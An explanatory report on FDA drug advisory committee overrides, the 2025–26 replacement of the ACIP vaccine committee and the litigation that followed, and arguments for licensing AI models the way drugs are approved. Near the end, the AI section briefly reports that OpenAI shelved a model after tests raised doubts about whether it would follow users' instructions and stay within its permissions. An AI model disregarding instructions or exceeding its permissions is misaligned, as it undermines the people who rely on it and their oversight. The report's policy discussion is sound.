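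The FDA's own staff were split. Its clinical reviewers were favourable, while its statistical reviewer thought that the evidence fell short. On 6 November 2020 the agency put these questions to its committee:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the successful trial, taken alone, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does a smaller, earlier trial support that conclusion? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
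| Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Considering everything, can the successful trial serve as the main evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

Seven months later, on 7 June 2021, the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug reduced amyloid. The committee had voted on a similar question, the only one on which no member voted no. But a drug can clear amyloid without helping patients, and FDA officials had told the committee that they were not using amyloid as a substitute for evidence of benefit. The members therefore never debated the grounds for approval, and the FDA did not reconvene them to do so, although it had time.

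Three members resigned within days. One, David Knopman, had missed the meeting because he had worked on the trials. The others were Joel Perlmutter and Aaron Kesselheim. Kesselheim later co-wrote the study of 298 votes. His resignation means he is not a neutral observer of overrides, but the study uses public minutes that anyone can check.

The approval did not make aducanumab widely available. In April 2022 Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug and end the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the committee's question about whether the drug works remains unanswered. The company said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and was not acting on concerns about safety or effectiveness.

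Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have since modestly slowed decline in large trials. These results make the FDA's view of amyloid more plausible than it seemed to many critics in 2021. They do not show that aducanumab worked, or that the agency was right to change the basis for approval without consulting its advisers again.

### The FDA's case for departing from votes

The FDA is legally responsible for the decision, and its reviewers know far more about an application than the committee does. They spend months studying the data on individual patients, while advisers read briefing documents for two or three weeks and meet for a day. Reviewers can also consider evidence that arrives after the vote.

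A vote may also not cover all the FDA's options. The lowagliflozin committee might vote no out of concern for patients with heart disease, and the agency could then approve the drug only for patients without it. Advisers may also want a higher standard of proof than the law requires, or give less weight than the agency does to patients who have no other treatment.

The FDA is also sometimes more cautious than its advisers. It asked the maker of the cancer drug atezolizumab to withdraw two uses that the agency's advisers had voted to keep. If committee votes were binding, the FDA could not provide this protection or correct a badly informed vote.

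These arguments justify giving the FDA the last word, but they are weaker as reasons for not explaining its decisions. The agency does not routinely explain why it rejects advice. With aducanumab, part of the problem was that the public learned the new grounds for approval only after the drug was approved.

### Which drugs reach a committee

By 2021, the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee had fallen to 6%, and the number of drug committee meetings of all kinds had fallen from 50 in 2012 to 18. Daval and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including the work each meeting requires, greater reliance on the agency's own reviewers, and disruption from the pandemic. They doubt that the pandemic explains much, because committees could easily meet online.

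In 2021, about 94% of new drugs reached the market without a committee's advice, so the FDA had no vote to overrule for those drugs. An agency could follow every committee vote and still get hardly any outside review if it referred only three drugs a year.

The FDA chooses which drugs to refer to its advisers, and this could bias the agreement rate in either direction. It mostly refers difficult cases, where experts are more likely to disagree with it, so the rate might be higher if it referred every drug. But it can also skip a meeting when it expects unwelcome advice, which keeps a possible disagreement out of the figures. Its choice of questions and temporary members can also influence the vote.

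Reshma Ramachandran, a health researcher at Yale, told KFF Health News that the FDA often uses committees to help settle disagreements among its own staff. When the staff are split, some of them will agree with the committee however it votes. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether the committee persuaded the agency, strengthened one side of an internal argument, or predicted what officials were going to do anyway.

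### The fall in meetings in 2025

In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from committees that vote on individual drugs. He called the meetings redundant and a great deal of work for companies and the FDA. He preferred to ask committees general questions, such as how trials of Duchenne drugs should measure success, because the answers would apply to many companies.

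A few days later Tidmarsh denied saying the agency would abandon the meetings, according to BioSpace's *FDA Flip-Flops on Scrapping Adcomms*. The health department said the FDA would continue to decide case by case whether to hold them. But the FDA had held only seven committee meetings since President Trump's return in January, compared with 22 over the same period a year earlier. It held no more on individual drugs for the rest of the year.

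Califf, too, had earlier wanted committees to spend more time on questions that affect many products, according to Citeline's *US FDA Advisory Committees' Future*. But he told KFF Health News that he found Tidmarsh's reasoning "hard to follow", because it helps FDA staff to hear other experts' views before they decide.

Tidmarsh argued that the public no longer needed the meetings because the FDA had begun publishing its rejection letters. Peter Lurie replied that the FDA uses the letters to explain decisions it has already made, but holds the meetings to get advice before it decides. Rejection letters also don't cover approvals, so they would not have helped anyone who objected to the approval of aducanumab. The FDA has since repeatedly paused publication of the letters.

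Under Commissioner Makary, the FDA also invited experts to discuss broad subjects, such as antidepressants and hormone replacement therapy, on panels that were not advisory committees. KFF Health News describes the panel members as handpicked scientists who shared Makary's views. Diana Zuckerman, who runs a health research group and attended the hormone panel in July 2025, said the public had no chance to study the material beforehand or comment on it. Makary had wanted the FDA to remove a prominent warning from hormone treatments, and in November the agency announced it would remove most of the warning.

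Such a panel can still provide useful information, and Makary may have been right about the warning. But if an official picks experts who already agree with him, their support gives the public little extra reason to trust his decision. An agency that consults only such panels will almost never overrule them.

### Two votes in July 2026

On 30 April 2026, the FDA resumed committee meetings on individual drugs with two AstraZeneca cancer drugs, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*. In July, the FDA asked a committee about two treatments that the agency had already rejected.

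One was deramiocel, Capricor Therapeutics' cell therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had cancelled a committee meeting on the therapy planned for July 2025 and rejected the therapy that month. Capricor then submitted results from a Phase 3 trial, which it said had met its main goals. The FDA's scientists disputed this. The committee voted 9 to 3 that the results did not provide substantial evidence that deramiocel helped patients with heart disease caused by Duchenne (Fidler 2026, *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*). The FDA did not directly ask the committee about the therapy's effect on other muscles (FDA Law Blog, *The FDA AdComm Reboot*).

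In November the FDA rejected deramiocel again. It accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding and changes to the statistical plan after the fact (Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*).

The other treatment was RP1, a modified virus from Replimune that doctors inject into melanomas, a type of skin cancer. The FDA had rejected it twice. The committee voted 10 to 3 that the trial results were "evaluable and clinically meaningful" (Carey, *Replimune’s RP-1 for melanoma wins over FDA adcom*). Al-Faruque (2026), in *This Week at FDA*, loosely describes the vote as a recommendation for the drug. In the trial, which had no comparison group, about a quarter of patients responded to RP1 combined with an existing drug.

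The FDA granted RP1 accelerated approval on 6 August, a week after the vote. Gardner (2026), in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug*, reports that the advisers disputed FDA scientists' arguments and, along with doctors and patients, persuaded the agency to reconsider. A Phase 3 trial should show in late 2027 whether to keep the drug on the market.

Both decisions count as agreement with the committee, but the committee probably mattered more to the RP1 decision. The FDA had rejected deramiocel once and its scientists were sceptical, so it might well have rejected the treatment again without a vote. The agency changed its position on RP1, though pressure from doctors and patients makes it hard to say how much the vote contributed.

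The July vote on peptides shows another limit of the agreement rate. If the FDA follows the committee, researchers will count that as respect for independent advice, even though Perrone (2026) reported before the meeting, in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals*, that some members promoted the products.

By September the FDA was calling advisory committees a "cornerstone" of its work, a year after Tidmarsh called some of their meetings redundant. The policy could easily change again. Some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

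### Whether committees should vote

A vote forces each expert to take a position and lets the public easily check whether the FDA followed the advice. But an adviser who is 51% sure has to give the same answer as one who is certain. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* (2025) searched the transcripts of cancer drug meetings from 2008 to 2022 for members who said they struggled to choose between yes and no, and recorded their reasons.

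Members of the aducanumab committee could vote "uncertain" as well as yes or no, which separated those who thought the evidence was bad from those who could not tell. This gave the FDA more information, but it could also let advisers avoid a hard choice. More than half of the members voted "uncertain" on the question about the drug's biological effect.

How a committee votes can also depend on the wording of the question, such as whether members are asked "Should the FDA approve this drug?" or "Should the FDA wait for the next trial?" Daval and colleagues found that wording varied a great deal between meetings and recommended research into how it affects votes.

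If advisory committees stopped voting, the FDA would still hear their reasons, but it would be much harder to show that the agency had overruled them. After a four-hour discussion with no vote, officials could usually find some remarks that supported their decision. This may be partly why most committee members want to keep voting on a drug's benefits and risks.

### Proposals for reform

One proposal would require the FDA to publish written reasons whenever it departs from a vote. If it approved lowagliflozin after a vote of 7 to 5 against, it would have to answer the seven members' concerns about heart attacks. The agency already has to give reasons when it does not consult a committee about a drug with a new active ingredient. Written reasons would not stop a determined commissioner from overruling a committee, but they would let outsiders see whether the decision was based on new evidence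 or on a different judgement of the old evidence.

The FDA could also consult a committee again before approving a drug the committee had opposed. This would have been most useful for aducanumab, because the agency changed the grounds for approval. But if a large new trial clearly answers the committee's objections, a second meeting might only delay a useful drug.

Neither change would affect drugs that never reach a committee. To cover those drugs, the FDA would need clearer rules on when to hold a meeting. Kevin Bugin, an official in its new drugs office, said before the 2025 changes that the agency was considering such a policy, partly because meetings take so much work to plan (Citeline's *For US FDA, Modernizing Advisory Committees Includes How Meetings Are Scheduled*). Rules written to save work could reduce the number of meetings further, but if meetings were required based on a drug's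 risks or on disagreement among FDA reviewers, it would be harder for the agency to avoid overruling its advisers by not consulting them.

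## US vaccine advisers overruled and replaced, 2021 to 2026

Between 2021 and 2026, US health officials overruled, bypassed and replaced the experts who advise them on vaccines. An FDA commissioner who wants to approve a drug but expects its advisory committee to vote no could likewise approve the drug despite the vote, skip the meeting, or appoint new members who are likely to vote yes. Only the first would show up in the override rates that researchers calculate for drug committees.

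### The two vaccine committees

The FDA's Vaccines and Related Biological Products Advisory Committee (VRBPAC) advises the agency on whether a vaccine is safe and effective. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should receive it. For a new flu vaccine, VRBPAC might consider whether the FDA should approve it for adults aged 50 and over. ACIP would then consider whether all or only some of those adults should receive it.

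ACIP dates from 1964. Its working groups study the evidence, and the full committee debates it and votes in public. Members consider a recommendation's benefits, harms, cost, fairness and practicality, according to IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026). The CDC's director can then adopt, change or reject the recommendation.

ACIP's votes matter more than most advice because Congress has written the committee into other laws. The federal judge Brian Murphy described several of them in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit over the committee:

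- Private insurers must cover the vaccines that ACIP recommends, at no cost to the patient.
- Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, must cover them too.
- Veterans' health benefits follow ACIP's schedule for adults.
- The Vaccines for Children programme, which serves low-income children among others, buys the vaccines on a list that ACIP draws up.

Nearly 600 laws and regulations in US states and territories also refer to ACIP's recommendations, for example in rules on school entry, according to the Department of Justice's *Defendants-Appellants’ Motion to Calendar Oral Argument at the Earliest Available Date* (2026).

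ACIP cannot by itself require private insurers to cover a vaccine, because its recommendations take effect only when the CDC's director adopts them. It has more direct power over the Vaccines for Children program, since the law requires the health secretary to buy the vaccines on the committee's list. An FDA drug committee has no comparable power. Whoever chooses ACIP's members therefore influences what insurers and the government pay for, as well as the expert advice doctors receive.

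### COVID-19 boosters

Officials were already departing from their vaccine advisers' votes under President Biden. On 17 September 2021 VRBPAC voted 16 to 2 against approving a booster dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine for everyone aged 16 and over. It then unanimously supported boosters for people aged 65 and over and for those at high risk of severe disease. Five days later the FDA authorised boosters for both groups and for adults whose jobs or living conditions often exposed them to the virus. In an informal poll, VRBPAC's members had supported including health workers and others at similar risk.

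On 23 September ACIP voted on which of these people should get a booster:

| Group | ACIP's vote | The CDC director's decision |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 65 and over, and residents of long-term care homes | 15 to 0 in favour | Should have a booster |
| People aged 50 to 64 with certain medical conditions | 13 to 2 in favour | Should have a booster |
| People aged 18 to 49 with certain medical conditions | 9 to 6 in favour | May have a booster |
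| People aged 18 to 64 at risk because of their job or where they live | 9 to 6 against | May have a booster |

Rochelle Walensky, then the CDC's director, accepted the first three votes and overruled the last one within hours. Some members had objected that the job-related group might include almost any working adult. Walensky argued that officials must act on imperfect evidence in a pandemic. Her decision also brought the CDC into line with the FDA. Anyone could see that she had overruled the committee and on which point, because it had voted in public the same day.

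In November 2021 the FDA authorised boosters for all adults without calling another VRBPAC meeting, although the committee had rejected boosters for nearly the same population two months earlier. The agency said that VRBPAC had already discussed boosters at length and that the new requests raised no questions the committee needed to debate. ACIP met and unanimously supported the change. In March 2022 the FDA and the CDC made a second booster available to people aged 50 and over before either committee had voted on it. VRBPAC discussed general booster policy about a week later.

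The FDA had some reason to hurry in November 2021, because winter was approaching and Pfizer had reported results from a large booster trial since VRBPAC's vote. But the agency could have asked the committee, in a one-day online meeting, whether those results had changed its members' minds. As with aducanumab, the public never learned whether the advisers would have accepted the new case for approval.

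### Kennedy replaces ACIP

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, became health secretary in February 2025. On 27 May, without consulting ACIP, he told the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women. The CDC dropped the recommendation for pregnant women. For healthy children, it left the decision to parents and doctors instead of ending the recommendation as Kennedy had asked.

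On 9 June 2025 Kennedy removed all 17 members of ACIP. He announced the first replacements two days later and added more in September and in January and February 2026. His department also barred medical societies, which it called "special interest groups", from ACIP's working groups, where they had helped review evidence.

On the day of the removals, Kennedy wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that ACIP had persistent conflicts of interest and had become a rubber stamp for vaccines, and that new members would help restore public trust. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, so without the removals President Trump's appointees would not have formed a majority until 2028.

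A new government can reasonably want to choose some of its own advisers, but expert committee members serve overlapping terms partly so that one official cannot choose the whole panel at once. Conflicts of interest could justify removing particular members or tightening the rules, as Congress did for the FDA's committees in 2007. They are a weaker reason for removing everyone, and they don't justify choosing replacements who know less about vaccines.

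The new committee soon began to change the recommendations:

| Date | Change | ACIP's part |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Flu vaccines should not contain thimerosal, a preservative made with mercury | Voted for it |
| September 2025 | COVID-19 vaccination becomes an individual decision for adults and children | Voted for it |
| December 2025 | Hepatitis B vaccination becomes an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative | Voted for it, 8 to 3 |
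| January 2026 | The CDC cuts the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 | None |

In September the committee also recommended against a combined vaccine for measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox in children under four, and postponed its vote on hepatitis B (Lee, 2025, *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here’s What to Know*).

Doctors give a "routine" vaccine unless there is a medical reason not to, whereas for an individual decision, the doctor and the patient or parent discuss whether to give it at all. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns in its *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2026) that this change could bring back hepatitis B in children. ACIP recommended the vaccine for all newborns in 1991, and childhood cases have since fallen from about 16,000 a year to fewer than 20.

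In December 2025 Trump asked the health department to compare the US childhood vaccine schedule with those of other countries. On 5 January 2026 Jim O'Neill, then running the CDC, issued a shorter US schedule. Vaccines against flu, rotavirus and hepatitis A were among those no longer routinely recommended. O'Neill cited talks with health officials from Japan, Germany and Denmark and recommendations from the heads of the FDA, the NIH and the agency that runs Medicare. Kennedy had by then chosen every member of ACIP, but the committee took no part in the decision. The department's supporting review did cite two recent ACIP votes.

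### The ruling of March 2026

The American Academy of Pediatrics, which represents children's doctors, and other medical groups sued Kennedy in July 2025. They first challenged his May order on COVID-19 vaccines, and later also challenged the new committee, three of its votes and the January schedule. On 16 March 2026 Judge Murphy suspended much of what they had challenged until he could decide the whole case. To do that, he had to find that the groups would probably win and that waiting would cause harm no later ruling could repair.

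Government lawyers argued that the January schedule was only a set of recommendations and that federal law left its contents to the health department. They relied on the secretary's general power to "assist" and "advise" the states on public health. At a hearing, Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, and the government's lawyer said no.

Murphy replied that Congress had repeatedly named ACIP in laws about who pays for vaccines, and that those references would be pointless if the CDC could rewrite the schedule without the committee. He also found that the only reason the department had given for abandoning decades of practice was that the President had asked for a review.

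Murphy ruled that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before changing the schedule, but he did not decide whether its director must follow them. Walensky's 2021 decision would meet that requirement because she overruled ACIP after it voted, but O'Neill's would not because he bypassed the committee.

Murphy also found that the new ACIP probably broke FACA's rule that a committee must be fairly balanced. He relied on the committee's charter, which calls for members who know about vaccines or immunisation. He found that six of the 15 members in March 2026 had no apparent expertise in vaccines and three had some relevant experience but not enough. They included a psychiatrist, an emergency doctor and a professor of operations management who had published two papers on vaccines. He did not fault four others, and he assumed that the two newest members were qualified because Kennedy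 had appointed them after the groups asked for the suspension.

Murphy also faulted the way Kennedy chose the members. Recruiting ACIP members had usually taken about two years, during which the CDC invited applications widely, collected references and conflict-of-interest forms, and had a steering committee review the candidates. Kennedy had been in office for less than four months when he named the first replacements, and the department had not published the usual call for nominations. Murphy concluded that Kennedy had paid little, if any, attention to the legal requirement that the committee be balanced.

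The medical groups had also argued that most of the new members shared Kennedy's opposition to vaccines. Murphy based his decision on the members' expertise instead, and did not rule on whether Kennedy had improperly influenced the committee. His reasoning would therefore be little help against a secretary who appointed 15 vaccine experts who already agreed with the secretary. It also rests on limited evidence, because the government had submitted only the short biographies on ACIP's website. Murphy acknowledged that fuller evidence might show that some members were better qualified.

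The medical groups wanted Murphy to forbid the committee to meet, while the government wanted him to suspend only as many members as necessary to restore balance. Murphy said that choosing which members to keep would amount to designing the committee himself, so he suspended all 13 whose appointments the groups had challenged. He also suspended the January schedule and every vote those members had taken. He left Kennedy's May 2025 order alone because it was unclear whether a court could still review it.

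Murphy did not reinstate the 17 members Kennedy had removed. That left ACIP with two members able to serve, too few to hold a meeting.

### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 members. It did not ask the appeals court to restore their votes or the January schedule. The Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) sets out its main arguments:

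- Appointing an adviser harms nobody. Any harm comes later, if the CDC's director adopts what the committee recommends, so opponents should challenge that decision.
- Courts can review an agency's final decisions, and an appointment is only a step towards one.
- Even if the committee was unbalanced, Murphy went too far by suspending members he had not found unqualified.

The department warned that other judges could copy Murphy and check the credentials of advisers across the government. Jonathan Turley, a legal commentator, also criticized Murphy in *Murphy's Law* (2026), pointing out that the Supreme Court had already rebuked him twice in immigration cases, though that does not show that Murphy was wrong about ACIP.

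The American Academy of Pediatrics and the other groups reply that Murphy left Kennedy free to appoint a new committee, as long as it is lawful and balanced. They note that the government does not claim in its brief that the suspended committee was balanced. They fear that if the government wins, Kennedy could reinstate the same people. The Department of Justice told Murphy in July that Kennedy would instead form "a different ACIP" and bear the judge's comments in mind.

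Both sides' positions could cause problems. If opponents can challenge only the final policies, an unbalanced committee could keep meeting while they fought its recommendations one at a time. If they can also challenge appointments, anyone who dislikes a new member has a reason to sue, and a committee could spend years without enough members to meet. Fourteen states and the governor of Pennsylvania have already challenged ACIP's new membership in a separate lawsuit in California.

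Three judges of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 6 October 2026 (Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Chief Judge David Barron said Murphy had not explained what legal authority he had to block the appointments or why blocking them was justified. Barron also found it hard to tell what harm the suspension was meant to prevent. Andrew Pincus, the medical groups' lawyer, said the suspension protected public health.

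The judges' questions at the hearing suggest they may narrow or overturn this part of the ruling, but such questions don't reliably predict decisions. Georgetown Law's page tracking the case, *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v Kennedy et al*, listed no decision in late October, and IDSA Reporter mentioned none on 10 November.

### A committee that cannot meet

ACIP did not meet between the March ruling and the October hearing. It had cancelled two meetings by then, and Raymond reported that it would probably cancel a third, planned for 21 to 23 October. Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the CDC's decisions on vaccines had stopped.

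Meanwhile, the FDA continued to approve vaccines. It scheduled a VRBPAC meeting on a new mRNA flu vaccine for 18 June 2026 and approved the vaccine on 5 August for adults aged 50 and over. ACIP could not recommend it, so the law requiring insurers to cover recommended vaccines did not yet apply. The Department of Justice cited this vaccine in pressing for a quick court ruling. The medical groups answered that people would be able to get flu vaccines that autumn whatever happened in court.

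The government says Kennedy cannot rebuild the committee because Murphy might block his new choices too. The medical groups accuse the health department of stalling for months before it asked for a faster appeal, according to Law360's *Med Groups Slam HHS 'Red Herring' Bid To Fast-Track Appeal*. Murphy's ruling does not forbid new appointments, but it does not specify which candidates would be acceptable.

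Walensky, who overruled ACIP in 2021, spoke at a conference in October 2026 about what the country loses without it. She said nobody had settled whether babies should get an extra, early dose of measles vaccine during the current outbreak, or whether people over 75 need a second vaccination against RSV, a lung infection. IDSA Reporter, which covered her talk, belongs to the Infectious Diseases Society of America, one of the groups suing Kennedy.

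Medical societies have published their own vaccine schedules to fill the gap. Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, called this a "Band-Aid" because the societies lack the resources to replace ACIP. They also have no legal role like ACIP's, since federal insurance laws refer to its recommendations, not theirs. When the American Academy of Pediatrics published a schedule in August 2025, Kennedy warned that doctors who departed from the CDC's list could lose their legal protection if a vaccine injured someone.

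The administration has also tried to shape vaccine policy without waiting for the appeal. An executive order published in June 2026 directed the CDC and ACIP to bring the childhood schedule closer to those of other developed countries, which comes close to giving the committee its conclusion in advance. In August Trump signed another order recommending fewer vaccines for most children and urging parents to space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

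Kennedy's department also gave ACIP a new charter in June. It narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines and puts more emphasis on other ways to prevent disease. Critics quoted in CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* think it could help Kennedy limit vaccination further. A charter can also affect who qualifies as an expert, and Murphy relied on the old one to judge the members' qualifications. If the government rewrites a committee's role, it may be able to defend members who would have been unsuitable under the old charter.

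Another panel, the National Vaccine Advisory Committee, last met in 2024. Kennedy began looking for new members for it in August 2026, according to Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026). His department is accepting nominations for ACIP until 31 December.

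## Arguments for and against reviewing AI models as medicines are reviewed

In October 2026 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop neural networks, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern AI*, 2026). He said on a podcast that a company has to spend roughly a billion dollars convincing the FDA before it can sell a new drug, and that AI companies should face at least that much (Ifeng, *“Godfather of AI” Hinton proposes FDA-style approval*, 2026, in Chinese).

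The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed "An FDA for Algorithms" in a 2017 article. At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, the AI researcher Gary Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before AI systems reach the wider public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems.

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, compared the vetting of AI models with that of drugs. After Trump signed his executive order on frontier models in June, David Sacks, who has advised him on AI, denied that it created an FDA for AI. The order supports Sacks's denial, because it leaves release decisions to the developers.

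### Three proposals under one name

Suppose an AI company has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Programmers could use it to repair the flaws, and criminals could use it to break into hospitals. People who want the company to face a medical style of review might have any of three bodies in mind:

| | Licensing agency | Public advisory committee | Confidential monitoring board |
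|---|---|---|---|
| Medical counterpart | The FDA | An FDA advisory committee | A DSMB |
| What it would do | Decide whether the company may release the model | Debate the evidence in public and advise whoever decides | Follow confidential test results and advise the company |
| If the company disagrees | It cannot legally release the model | It can release the model unless an agency forbids it | It can release the model anyway |
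| Whether it needs a new law | Yes | Not if it advises an existing agency | No |

Hinton and Altman were asking for licensing, and most of the published arguments are about licensing too. But someone could reject a licensing agency as too slow or too powerful and still want outside experts to question AI companies in public.

The case for requiring a licence assumes that the product can do serious harm that buyers cannot detect, that the seller has reason to play down the danger, that tests before release can reveal it, that outside experts can judge those tests, and that preventing the harm is worth the delay. The case for the two advisory bodies depends on most of the same assumptions, but a mistake does less harm when the company is free to ignore the advice.

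### Harm that buyers cannot detect

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models, opens with a mass poisoning in 1937. That year an American company, S.E. Massengill, began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for strep throat. Its laboratory had checked the liquid's flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Neither the patients nor their doctors could have recognised the poison by looking at the bottle. In 1938 Congress required companies to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

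In *Safe before sale*, a 2023 paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop argue that AI now needs similar treatment. They interviewed 20 experts and compared foundation models (general-purpose models on which other companies build products) with the medical devices that the FDA considers riskiest. They concluded that the models are at least as complex and that their risks may be just as severe, partly because millions of people use them across the whole economy.

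Buyers' caution may protect people even less in AI than in medicine. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that the organisation that buys an AI system is often not the one harmed if it goes wrong. For example, when an employer buys software to screen job applicants, the software's mistakes harm the applicants. Likewise, criminals could use the security model to steal records from a hospital that never bought it.

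This premise is weakest on the size of the harm. Congress acted in 1938 after a poison had killed a known number of people, whereas the worst dangers of AI are still forecasts. Stein and Dunlop call the modelling of these risks "poor or non-existent", but they argue that the FDA gained most of its powers only after disasters and that governments should not wait for one in AI. That is a good reason to investigate the risks early, but it does not show that they are large enough to justify banning unlicensed models.

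### Whether companies play down the danger

A developer collects most of the profit from a successful model, while the harm from a dangerous one may fall on people who never dealt with the company. Competition makes this worse, because a company that tests longer may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Certified Safe* cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI pressed its safety team to rush tests to meet a launch date.

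A company also has little reason to look for dangers unless it is required to. The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised on AI Now's project, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until the FDA made companies produce evidence. On this view, the main benefit of requiring a licence may be the research companies do to obtain it, whether or not the agency grants it.

However, AI companies do not behave quite like a seller hiding a defect. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ifeng reported that OpenAI shelved its newest model shortly before Hinton spoke, after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow users' instructions and stay within its permissions.

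But a company loses much less by warning about AI in general than by delaying its own product. The warning may even help sales by making the technology sound powerful. Licensing could also favour the large companies that ask for it, if smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. AI Now raises this question about a licensing scheme that Microsoft supported. OpenAI's decision to hold back a model is better evidence of restraint because the company gave something up. But the decision did not bind any competitor, and OpenAI was free to reverse it.

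### Whether tests can reveal the danger

Before a drug trial begins, the FDA and the company agree on endpoints, the outcomes that will determine whether the drug has worked. Lowagliflozin's main endpoint, for example, is a change in blood sugar. AI developers have no endpoints as settled as these, but they can look for problems before release. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In a sandbox, a small number of people use it under controlled conditions. A developer can also release a model to vetted researchers first, much as a drug company tests a new compound on a few dozen volunteers before giving it to thousands.

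Stein and Dunlop propose that a regulator use evidence like this to decide whether a foundation model may go on the market. They accept that no one yet knows what standards a model should have to meet. At first, the regulator would mainly require companies to disclose what they had tested and found, and it would set firmer standards as it learned. They argue that the FDA built its expertise in a similar way.

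AI Now doubts that this approach suits general-purpose models. The institute brought together former officials, doctors, lawyers, computer scientists and others to discuss whether the United States needs an FDA for AI, and many of them concluded, "No, at least not in that exact form." They objected that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. Doctors prescribe lowagliflozin for diabetes, so a trial in people with diabetes tests roughly what will happen in practice. The same AI model might write software, answer medical questions and sort job applications, and a good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will perform on the others.

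The institute therefore thinks FDA-style review works best for particular applications, such as a hiring tool. For the underlying model, it suggests regulators might learn more from how governments manage risks to the whole financial system. It would still require developers to document their models and training data, because otherwise nobody could properly evaluate the products built on those models.

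AI Now also points out that the FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, and that there is no agreed way to measure the benefits of AI. The agency can approve a toxic cancer drug because it knows how much longer patients live when they take it. The security model is useful and dangerous because of the same ability. A reviewer who considered only the danger would always have a reason to refuse the model, but there is no standard measure of the benefit to weigh against that danger.

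The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are similarly cautious in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that a simple version of drug-style approval would suit frontier AI poorly, because it is hard to define the product when many companies modify and combine models, and because the possible harms are unusually uncertain. They do not reject approval altogether, and they expect better testing methods to remove some of the obstacles.

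Stein and Dunlop concede part of this. Stein told Hendrix (2023) that the FDA model mainly covers risks that clinical trials can reveal. (The interview, *An FDA for AI?*, shares its title with Carpenter and Ezell's paper.) But he and Dunlop see a danger in leaving review to the application stage, because by then hundreds of companies may have built products on a model, and withdrawing it would be much harder. They would review the model first and then its riskiest uses.

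The two sides are closer than they seem, because they have different harms in mind. Testers can check whether a model can help someone break into a hospital's network by asking it to break into a copy of one, and they don't need a list of its other uses to do so. But no test of the model alone could predict how it will affect schools or the job market. An approval system could reasonably cover the harms that testers can check for and leave the rest to other rules. Even then, passing a test would be weaker evidence of safety than failing it would be of danger, because testers may miss some of the model's abilities.

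### When approval would have to come

A drug can't hurt patients while it sits in a laboratory, so the FDA can wait until the company wants to give it to people. An AI model can be dangerous before its release. A foreign government could steal it as soon as it exists, or the developer could put it to work inside the company. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that a company should need approval twice, once before training a model and again before releasing it. The process draws less on the FDA than on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies new types of aircraft, and it has four steps:

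1. Before training any model that will use more than a set amount of computing power, the company applies for permission. It describes the model, estimates what it will be able to do and shows that its security is adequate.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements the model must meet, and the company plans an experiment for each one.
3. After training, the company runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
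4. If the model meets every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that states how the company may release it and which safeguards it must maintain.

The proposal relies heavily on the FAA's safety record of only two deaths in US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, despite more than ten million flights a year. That figure excludes two crashes abroad of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Those crashes had to do with how the FAA certifies aircraft, because the agency had approved a flight-control system on the plane that it did not fully understand. In January 2025, a collision between an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington killed another 67 people, though it had little to do with certification.

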